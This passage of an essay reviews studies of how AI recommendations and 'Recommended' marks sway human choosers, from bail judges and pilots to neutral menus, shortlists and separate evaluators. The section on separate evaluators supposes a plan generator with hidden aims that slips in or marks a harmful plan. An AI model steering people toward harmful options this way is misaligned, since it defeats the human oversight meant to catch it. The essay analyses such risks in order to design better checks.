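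The shift in c may also occur without any change in people's own standards. Someone who copies the AI's answers on hard puzzles will show a lower c if the AI says yes more readily than they do. It is also unclear whether exploring the evidence without a recommendation shifts people's judgments less than seeing a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the group that explored the evidence and people who had no AI, but they did not show that this group differed from the one given a bare recommendation. The two groups' shifts, −0.09 and −0.19, each with a standard error of 0.06, are too close to establish a difference. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but not a different criterion, which the researchers take as a sign that expertise offers no protection. But the participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the result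 may not carry over to professionals.

A mark can turn a choice among several plans into a yes-or-no judgment about one. Someone who starts with the marked plan may ask only whether it is good enough, and look at the others only if it isn't. If the mark also lowers their standard for "good enough", people will accept more bad plans.

Someone choosing between plans can also reject them all, or decide they don't yet know enough to pick one. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. When AI advice was available, hardly anyone declined, whether they had to ask for the advice or it simply appeared. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people with AI advice decline more often, but still far less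 often than people without it. Those with the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was wrong, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more relevant here, because a person who would otherwise have rejected all four plans may instead take the one marked as preferred.

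### Cover against blame

The pilots and puzzle-solvers had little at stake. People who are held responsible for a choice at work may follow a recommendation even if it doesn't change their opinion of the options, because a mistake looks more excusable if they were following advice.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies this effect in about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. An algorithm scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or getting arrested again. The judge could hear whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants with low or moderate risk (scores below 14). It added no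 recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still require money from any defendant if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so it told a judge who already knew the level nothing new about the defendant. If recommendations work only by informing people, this one should have changed nothing. Albright compares that theory with one in which recommendations reduce blame. In her model, a judge requires money when

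chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge estimates a 20% chance of misconduct and the blame for it would count as 10, so the expected blame for leniency is 2. If the expected downside of requiring money is 1.5, the judge requires it. Now suppose the judge can point to an official recommendation, which reduces the blame to 6. The expected blame for leniency falls to 1.2, so the judge lets the defendant go without paying, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20%.

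After the law changed, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. This comparison covers everyone below the cutoff, so Albright also compared cases just on either side of it. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 are nearly equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 got the recommendation. From then on, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 points more likely to receive leniency than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of the defendants below the cutoff had felony convictions. That leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received leniency.

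Albright checked several other ways the law could have had this effect. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, she looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label's effect was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

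Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information, but leniency still rose by about 15 points, from 66%. She left out some minor offences because the law directed police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which might have changed the mix of defendants.

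These checks make it hard to explain the change as a response to new information about risk, but they don't prove that fear of blame caused it. Judges could also see a recommendation in state law as a sign of what the legislature wants, and some may have followed it out of respect for the law or to avoid having to give a reason. Albright says only that the results are consistent with the blame theory, and her evidence about blame itself is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

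The study also doesn't show that the judges' decisions got worse. The legislature chose a cutoff that recommended leniency in 90% of cases, when judges had been lenient in only 32%. With the same risk scores, it could have matched what judges were already doing by setting the cutoff at about 4 instead of 14. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how someone weighs the harm of jailing people before trial against the harm of misconduct. The choice between "Ship fast" and "Robust & maintainable" similarly depends on how bad a bug would be.

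A "(Recommended)" label has far less authority than a state law, but it could offer a similar excuse. If a developer takes the recommended cache and it fails, they can tell their manager that the agent advised it, whereas if they choose another and it fails, they have to explain why they ignored the advice. So they might take the marked plan while privately believing that another is better. Reading the plans more carefully would not help, because the developer has already spotted the problem. McLaughlin and Spiess have modelled how recommendations can change people's preferences in this way as well as their beliefs.

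### Persuasive reasons

AI systems usually give reasons for their recommendations. In principle, these reasons should help choosers avoid the radiologists' mistake of treating an AI's prediction as new evidence. But reasons can also persuade people who don't check them.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this on 48 real proposals submitted to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They recruited 228 evaluators, 72 of whom they classed as experts, to decide which proposals should go on to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria that a failed proposal had not met. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

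AI help made evaluators 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Adding a rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, but on subjective criteria people followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave one. Experts were as easily swayed as everyone else. In mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more while considering an AI rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to find support. Still, it fits the idea that a rationale is useful when people can check it against something.

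A language model's rationale is also an unreliable record of how the model reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible stories that fit the recommendation. A fluent model can produce an equally convincing story for a wrong recommendation, so a convincing rationale is poor evidence that the recommendation is right.

The team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people screened proposals better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Rationales increased compliance without further improving quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a later version of the research in which only the bare recommendation improved decisions. In that version, people who read rationales were more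 likely to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The two versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, but adding a rationale to the bare recommendation did not improve decisions in either.

This partly supports using marks, since a bare verdict from a now-old model improved decisions in both versions. It also strongly influenced people's judgments. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the later version, evaluators who saw no AI agreed with its verdicts 54% of the time, while those who saw the verdicts agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. So the rationale seems to have changed which verdicts people followed more than how many. If people who saw a rationale followed more mistaken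 rejections, they could have made worse decisions despite a similar rate of agreement.

Another recent study found a similar problem in medicine. Primary care doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, and adding explanations to the AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good (DHInsights, 2026).

The coin-flip trial suggests that asking choosers to justify their decisions is a poor way to catch uncritical acceptance. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to explain their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some may have weighed the arguments and found them good, but a manager reading the explanations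 could not have told these analysts apart from colleagues who had just gone along.

The trial also suggests that marks on the smaller, earlier decisions may matter more than the mark on the final recommendation. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had an estimated effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, removing the mark from the final choice but leaving it on every earlier technical question may not make the final choice much more independent.

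### The information left in a choice

When a person's choice serves as a check on an AI system, its value depends on what the choice reveals about the person's own judgment. Information theory puts a ceiling on this, measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The earlier figure of 0.63 bits, for a chooser who takes the marked plan nine times in ten, is one case of a general formula. If the chooser takes the marked plan with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, the most a choice can carry beyond what the mark already shows is:

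p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(3/(1 − p))

The differences add up over repeated choices, for example when a system tries to learn what someone wants. With n bits, it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ possible sets of preferences. The table shows this limit for ten choices.

| How often the chooser takes the marked plan | Bits per choice, at most | Sets of preferences that ten choices can tell apart, at most |
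|---|---|---|
| 25% (no influence) | 2.00 | about 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 1.79 | about 250,000 |
| 75% | 1.21 | about 4,300 |
| 90% | 0.63 | about 77 |
| 99% | 0.10 | about 2 |

The analysts in the coin-flip trial chose between two options each time, so an independent choice could have carried one bit of information. They sided with the agent 86% of the time, so each choice carried at most about 0.58 bits beyond the agent's preference. The agent caused this loss of 0.42 bits, since the coin flips ruled out the possibility that it had simply predicted the analysts' choices.

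These figures are upper limits, and an overseer can learn much less from a choice. Suppose three people each review 100 marked plans, ten of which are bad, and each accept 90. The first rejects exactly the ten bad plans, so each decision provides 0.47 bits about whether the plan was bad, the maximum possible. The second rejects five bad plans and five good ones, which reduces the information to 0.09 bits. The third rejects ten plans at random, catches one bad plan on average, and provides no information. If a mark made the first reviewer judge like the second, about four fifths of the information would be lost and half the bad plans would be accepted, but the approval rate would still be 90%.

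An approval rate therefore can't show whether a human check is working. An organisation could learn more by slipping in plans it knows are bad, or by randomising the mark between equally good options, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did.

The loss also affects anyone who counts opinions. In the trial, separate coin flips determined each agent's preferences, so they varied between analysts. In ordinary use, many people consult the same model, which may well have the same preferences for all of them. If every agent had favoured the same option and the analysts had followed that preference as often as they did in the trial, about 43 of the 50 would have chosen it, even though the alternative was just as defensible. Readers of their reports could easily have mistaken the model's preference for a professional consensus.

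## Showing the plans without a mark

If marks lead people to search less and agree more readily, the simplest remedy is to leave them out. But deleting the word "(Recommended)" does not remove all of the system's influence, because the system that favors one plan also selects the others, chooses which facts to include and writes the descriptions. It is also uncertain whether people choose better without a mark, since in one of the most direct tests so far they chose slightly worse.

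### Building a neutral menu

To keep the menu neutral, the agent lists the criteria before it writes any plans. For the visit counter's cache, it might list how long each write takes, how many visits a crash would lose and how long the work will take. The developer can then add or remove criteria. If the agent chose the criteria after writing the plans, it might pick ones that suit the plan it already prefers.

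Next, the agent fills in every criterion for every plan, in the same units and at about the same length. Suppose there are three designs, one of which is a write-back cache that also keeps a log of recent changes on disk:

| | Write-through | Write-back | Write-back with a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per write | 8 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Visits lost in a crash | None | Up to 30 seconds' worth | Up to 1 second's worth |
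| Time to build | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| Best at | Keeping every visit, quick to build | Fast writes | |

If the agent doesn't know a figure, the table should list it as unknown. Leaving out the unknowns would make the plan the agent studied least look like the one with the fewest problems.

The last row lists what each plan is best at, without naming a best plan overall. Anyone can check these labels against the numbers. The cache with a log has no label because it isn't best at anything, even though many developers would be happy with a design that is fairly fast and loses almost nothing. Labeling it "best balance" would be a recommendation, because that judgment depends on how much a lost visit matters. The agent could instead state when each plan is the right choice. For the cache with a log, that is when writes must take less than 5 ms and a crash may lose no more than a few seconds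 of visits. Every plan worth showing should have some condition like this.

The plans' names shouldn't suggest a preference either. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which a decision aid openly recommended one plan, labelled "Plan A", over an alternative labelled "Plan B". A neutral menu can't use those names, because a "plan B" is a fallback. All the plans should have the same size and colour, with none already ticked. If the developer doesn't answer, the agent has to wait rather than use a default.

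Ordinary program code should shuffle the plans, and the menu should say that the order is random so that nobody mistakes it for a ranking. Shuffling doesn't stop people from favouring whatever comes first. Suppose a fifth of developers always take the top plan and the rest choose evenly among the three. In a fixed order, the top plan gets about 47% of the choices (0.2 + 0.8/3). With shuffling, each plan gets a third, so the system can't steer people by its choice of order, but a fifth of developers still get a random plan. Alternatively, people could sort the table by the criterion they care about most, so that the order reflects their priorities and not the system's.

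### How a preference leaks

Even colour highlights can steer experts. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator decide where to land in an emergency. A tablet showed a table of the surrounding airports, with the weather, runway conditions, flying time and fuel that would be left for each. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first group saw only the plain table. The second also saw possible problems highlighted in yellow and red, both during normal flight and in the emergency, but got no recommendations. The third saw the highlights and up to three recommended airports at the top of the table, but only once the emergency began. The fourth had the highlights during normal flight and the recommendations in the emergency.

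In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and Berlin was a sensible alternative. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the system highlighted in red for some pilots. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many who saw the highlighting found it hard to ignore, although they thought the runway was fine. One said it had made them look at Hanover instead.

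Wording can have the same effect. A generator can write that a write-back cache "may lose data in a crash" or that it "keeps all but the last 30 seconds of visits". Both are true, but the first sounds like a warning. Using the same template for every plan makes such differences easier to spot, though it doesn't remove them.

A weak extra plan can also steer people. Suppose the agent adds a write-through cache with a backup copy, which takes 9 ms per write, loses no visits and takes two days to build. Plain write-through is faster, quicker to build and just as safe, so nobody should choose the new plan. Write-back isn't better than the new plan in every way, because it loses visits in a crash. The decoy therefore makes plain write-through look better, and may attract people who would otherwise have picked write-back. Marketing researchers have studied this effect since the early 1980s. It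 seems to be most reliable when people compare options by their numbers, which is how a neutral menu presents them.

The agent needn't intend any of this. A model told to write four plans when it has only one good idea may add weaker versions of that idea. A program can remove any plan if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. But a decoy that is better on a trivial criterion will remain, and so will a set of near-copies. If three of the four plans are kinds of write-through, a developer who has no firm view and picks at random will choose write-through 75% of the time. Grouping the three under one heading, so that the developer first chooses between approaches, reduces this to 50%.

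Designers can test whether an unmarked menu still reveals the system's preference by asking people to guess which plan it prefers. With three plans, blind guesses are right a third of the time. A higher score doesn't prove that the menu gives the preference away, because people may have noticed that one plan is better, so a second group should guess from the bare facts. If 50% guess correctly from the full menu and 40% from the facts alone, the ten-point difference probably comes from the menu's wording or appearance. The test can't detect bias in which plans the system shows or which facts it reports, so someone also has to look for missing plans and criteria.

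### Choosing with and without a recommendation

Most experiments on advice introduce a recommendation and the information behind it at the same time. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. In the experiment, 142 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. Each vehicle had a travel time, a fuel cost and a score for how easily others could detect it, and the screen showed how much each of these mattered for the mission. Obstacles such as traffic changed the figures if they lay on a vehicle's path. Each mission had a correct answer, and students had 60 seconds to work it out.

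The system recommended a vehicle for half of the missions, outlining it in yellow and drawing it larger than the other. It made no recommendation for the remaining missions. About a third of the students saw no further information. The other students saw charts of the system's calculations, which sometimes contained errors, and had to say after each mission whether the charts were accurate.

| | With recommendation | Without recommendation | Effect size (partial η²) |
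|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct vehicle | 89% | 85% | 0.16 |
| Time taken for correct choices | 16.1 s | 17.4 s | 0.06 |
| Judged correctly whether the charts were accurate | 93% | 94% | 0.05 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to other factors. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one. Over 60 missions, the recommendations led to about two more correct choices. The students seemed to check the charts less carefully when they had a recommendation, as critics of marks would expect, but this led to less than one more misjudged chart over the 60 missions.

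The recommended vehicle was correct in 82.5% of missions, slightly less often than the students were without recommendations. The advice still raised their score to 89%. One likely reason is that the students could check the advice against the map. They also learned after every mission whether the system had been right, so they could work out how far to trust it. Good's theorem assumes that people know this, but people choosing between real plans rarely get such prompt feedback.

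Students with charts chose better than students without them when there was a recommendation, but no better when there wasn't. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the charts to help more when there was no recommendation to distract from them. But the charts' effect did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't show that charts help only when there is a recommendation.

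This task suits marks well because the students had no private information or preferences of their own to apply. They were also comparing vehicles by a few numbers, not reading plans written by an AI.

Pilots do have private information, and Zhang and colleagues designed the Hamburg scenario to see whether they would use it. When Hamburg closes, many other aircraft also tend to head for Hanover, the usual alternative, which soon runs out of room. The table had no column for traffic, and the system recommended Hanover. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

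| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

All four groups saw the same airports, so the experiment is a better guide to unmarked menus than the 1994 study by Layton and colleagues, where the pilots without computer suggestions had to draw their own routes. A gap as wide as six against one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Six against four is much weaker evidence, so it is unclear whether recommendations were more harmful than highlights. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

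The researchers chose this scenario to expose a weakness in the system, so it can't measure how often recommendations do harm. The pilots also dealt with an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack. In both cases nearly all of them chose the airport the system favoured (30 and 31 of the 32), whether or not they could see a recommendation.

Leaving out the recommendation did not necessarily slow pilots down either. After the engine failure, pilots with highlights alone decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, and pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the plain table decided about as quickly as the other two groups, since most pilots just checked the nearest airport. The table listed the airports by flying time unless the pilot or the system's recommendations changed the order. A random order would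 presumably have slowed pilots down, which is a reason to let the person choosing sort the options when time is short.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing about the system was having so much information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Several pilots said the system should only show which airports were suitable. In his thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) concludes that AI should support the steps that lead up to a decision and make any recommendation only towards the end.

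### Evidence for and against each plan

Besides listing facts, a menu can give the arguments for and against each plan. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach evaluative AI and introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. That shows the idea is appealing, though not that it leads to better decisions.

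Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. There are seven possible diagnoses, and the tool highlights the three that are reasonably likely without indicating which is most likely. The doctor can open any of them. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. An ordinary explanation would mostly give reasons for the system's own diagnosis.

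Part of Miller's case for showing evidence against an option comes from Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. If this holds more widely, having an early favourite is not in itself a problem, and a mark does harm when people stop looking for faults in the marked plan.

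Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for high-volume decisions, which probably include many of a coding agent's questions. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. He says the approach doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those it affects.

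Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this for estimating whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured evidence with a formula that goes back to I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free information:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | option) / P(feature | any other option)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 15% of the others do. Excellent construction is then four times as common among high-priced houses, and its weight is log 4, or about +1.4. If the house's location is half as common among high-priced houses as among the others, its weight is log ½, or about −0.7. Adding the two gives +0.7, which doubles the odds of a high price. If the three price bands were equally likely to begin with, the chance of a high price rises from one in three to one in two. (The addition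 treats the features as independent.)

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group's estimates were the most accurate. They agreed with the AI less often than the first group did when it was wrong, but also slightly less often when it was right.

The researchers had balanced the data so that the three prices were equally common, which meant the AI predicted the price with the largest total weight of evidence. People could therefore still work out the hidden prediction by adding up the evidence for each price. That may be a good thing, since anyone who does the addition can also change it. A buyer who thinks a fireplace shouldn't count can leave it out, which they can't do with a bare recommendation.

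A later experiment was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and working hours, and received £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Saying 70% about someone who does earn more than the median scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

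| Help from the AI | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The version meant to represent evaluative AI (last row) had the worst score. But the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the order may be due to chance. With only four estimates from each person, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm. The differences in time are firmer, with all three groups given evidence taking longer than both the group with no help and the group that saw only a recommendation.

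Kornowicz describes people's use of the evidence as superficial. Of the 91 who had to ask for it, 57 opened it for every estimate. But they usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, and the evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three facts on average, those who could ask for evidence mentioned 1.6, and those who saw only a recommendation mentioned two. This measure is indirect, because people who used the AI may have described that instead of listing facts. Still, the result doesn't suggest that evidence without a recommendation protects independent judgment.

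The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's evaluative version hid it behind buttons. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better than the people using it, since 44% of those working alone beat it. And with only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so seeing both sides of each helps less. A menu of four plans is closer to the house-price task. Benk and Miller's word puzzles add little support for either side, since people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people with no AI.

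### Unranked shortlists

Some of the pilots wanted the system to rule out bad airports and let them choose from the rest. An unranked shortlist does this. It gives the chooser much of what the AI knows, because the AI has already removed most of the options, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones the AI prefers.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested the idea on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to their neighbours. An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the program rescales the scores so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may then choose any move a for which

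score(a) + W ≥ score of the best move − ε

The number ε sets how much choice the player has. At 0, the list contains only the AI's top-scoring move, and at 1 it includes every move. W is a small random boost. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the moves score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. The player can always choose the first two. The move that scores 0.88 is included only if the boost is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time, and the last two are never included.

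The random boost is there to help find the best ε. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove a move. The boost makes the players' average results change smoothly with ε, so a search program can try values across the whole range, drop the stretches that do badly and look more closely at the rest.

The best results came when ε was about 0.1. Players with the shortlist did 29.65% better than players who could choose any move, and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The game scores players by how many tiles catch fire, so for every 100 tiles lost by unaided players, the AI would have lost about 72 and players with the shortlist about 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the human choice saved about two more tiles. Even that small gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best range of ε from the same games.

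The players' choices still added something, even though the AI was far better at the game than they were. If the AI had marked its preferred move and everyone had followed it, they would only have matched the AI. The shortlist blocked their worst moves and let them improve on the AI when its top moves were close. They also didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, which the radiologists found so hard.

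However, players couldn't choose a move outside the list. This did little harm in the game, because the AI had the same information about the forest as the player. With real plans, the AI may discard the best one because it lacks information that the chooser has. For example, an agent that hasn't been told that traffic will jump next week might drop write-back before the developer sees it. A compulsory shortlist is also a poor safeguard in a design like Drexler's, because someone who can't reject every plan can't stop a dangerous one. A plan generator could add a "none of these" option and let people open the discarded plans. That would probably give up some of the gain, because people could make the mistakes that the list had prevented. Straitouri and colleagues did not test a list that let people choose something outside it.

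The length of such a list can also mark a preferred option. When the AI rates one move clearly above the rest, the rule leaves only that move, and the player has no choice. A generator could avoid this by always showing at least two plans, but it would sometimes include one it rates much lower.

Choosing ε is also difficult in practice. The researchers found the best value by watching people play thousands of short games with clear scores, which cost £5,280. A company choosing between plans for a new factory has no comparable data, so it would have to guess how strict the list should be.

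### How many plans to show

A list of one plan gives the best results if the AI is always right, but people don't like it. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people watch videos of delivery drones that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. At the end of each video they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, but people could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. In the first nine videos exactly one action would save the drone, and people could always select it.

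People with a single available action were necessarily the most accurate, because that action was always right. They were also the fastest, but they felt the least autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy about 0.45 points lower than people with six actions did after the first video, and 0.88 points lower after the ninth. People with two actions felt significantly more autonomous than those with one, so even a very short list seems to affect people's sense of autonomy.

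Shortening the list from six actions to two had a less certain effect on accuracy. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. In a more detailed analysis, people with six actions started about 15 percentage points below people with two, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth round, so a short list may help beginners most.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also saved more drones. This doesn't show that autonomy improved their decisions, because they found out after each video whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control. The experiment also can't show what happens when the AI makes mistakes. If the AI were wrong one time in ten, people given only one action would lose at least a tenth of the drones, however well they understood the problem.

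For plans that depend on what someone wants, the right number also depends on how much they have already told the system. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this for an AI shopping assistant. The user describes what they want, the assistant offers n products and the user picks the best. The aim is to maximise

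fit of the chosen product − c × information in the description − s × log n

where c is the cost of describing one's wishes and s the cost of comparing products. A precise description allows a shorter list, and a vague one needs a longer list to cover the possibilities. Suppose there are three features on which the user might want a low, medium or high level. Covering every combination takes 27 products. If the user answers a question about one feature, nine are enough, and after a second answer three are.

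The best balance between description and comparison depends on how the assistant picks products. If it draws them at random from those it believes the user might want, which Dong and colleagues take to be the default for generative AI, it is often best to combine some description with a list of several products. If the assistant can lean its choices towards what the user said by just the right amount, it is best to rely entirely on description or comparison, whichever takes less effort. In an example with 15 features, Dong and colleagues arrive at a list of 15 products, although the growth rate they quote would give nine or ten.

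Such long lists make sense partly because the term log n adds as much effort for going from two products to four as for going from 50 to 100. That may be about right for headphones, where people can skip most of the list. Plans take longer to read, and someone responsible for the choice should read all of them. If each plan takes ten minutes, 15 plans take two and a half hours. Answering two questions first might take a minute and leave three plans, which take half an hour to read.

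## A recommendation from a separate evaluator

A neutral menu prevents the system's preference from swaying the chooser, but it also leaves out whatever the system knows about which plan is best. The recommendation could instead come from a separate evaluator, a person or AI system that did not write the plans. This works best if the evaluator and the generator make different mistakes, but language models make many of the same ones.

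### Why separate the roles

A generator that also marks a plan can make the same error twice. Suppose a coding agent has missed the billing code and assumes that nobody minds losing a few visits. None of its plans mentions billing, and it recommends write-back because it ranks the plans on the same assumption. If the developer asks it to check its recommendation, it will probably rely on that assumption again. An evaluator that starts again from the goal and the code has a better chance of finding the billing code.

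Hidden aims are a more serious worry. Suppose a generator slips one harmful plan into a menu of four, and the plan looks as good as the others. With no mark, someone who can't tell the plans apart takes the harmful one 25% of the time. If the generator marks the harmful plan and the chooser takes the marked plan nine times in ten, that rises to 90%. If a separate evaluator places the mark instead, and it spots and avoids the harmful plan half the time and otherwise marks a plan at random, it marks the harmful one in 12.5% of cases. The same chooser then takes the harmful plan about 14% of the time.

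An evaluator with the same hidden aim would bring the figure back to 90%. Even with separate roles, the generator still controls which plans are offered. It could write four harmful plans, so the evaluator must be able to reject them all and ask for more.

### The procedure

The generator submits its plans in a common format, without a ranking or scores that the evaluator could copy. A program removes any sign of which system wrote them, shuffles them and passes them to the evaluator, along with the chooser's goal and criteria. The evaluator judges each plan, preferably after checking the important facts for itself. The chooser then sees the menu with either the evaluator's verdict or only its criticisms.

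The order of the plans can change an AI evaluator's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open-weight models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers changed which one the model preferred in 55.4% of cases. The program should therefore show the evaluator the plans in several orders and combine the results, rather than shuffle them only once.

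Length can also affect an evaluator's ranking. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges ranked a medical answer 1.31 places higher out of eight, on average, when it was twice as long. The longer answers may well have been more complete. But a generator could exploit this tendency by writing more about the plan it prefers, so the format should limit the length of each plan.

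### What agreement is worth

Suppose one of three plans is best, and the generator and the evaluator each pick it 70% of the time. Neither sees the other's pick, their errors are independent, and their wrong picks are split evenly between the other two plans. Both pick the best plan in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7), and both pick the same wrong plan in 4.5% (0.3 × 0.3 × ½). They therefore agree in 53.5% of cases, and they are right in about 92% of those (0.49 ÷ 0.535).

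In the other 46.5% of cases they disagree. One of the two picks is then the best plan about 90% of the time, but each pick alone is the best only 45% of the time.

Adding an equally good evaluator doesn't make the mark itself more accurate. Someone who always follows the evaluator is right 70% of the time, the same as someone who always follows the generator. The benefit is knowing which choices need more thought. If the chooser accepts the shared pick when the systems agree, and is right 60% of the time when they disagree, the total comes to about 77%:

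0.49 + 0.465 × 0.60 ≈ 0.77

The chooser gains from this arrangement as long as they are right more than 45% of the time when the systems disagree.

If the evaluator is an exact copy of the generator, the two always agree but are right only 70% of the time. A chooser who wrongly assumed their choices were independent would estimate the risk of error at 8% when it was 30%.

### Self-preference

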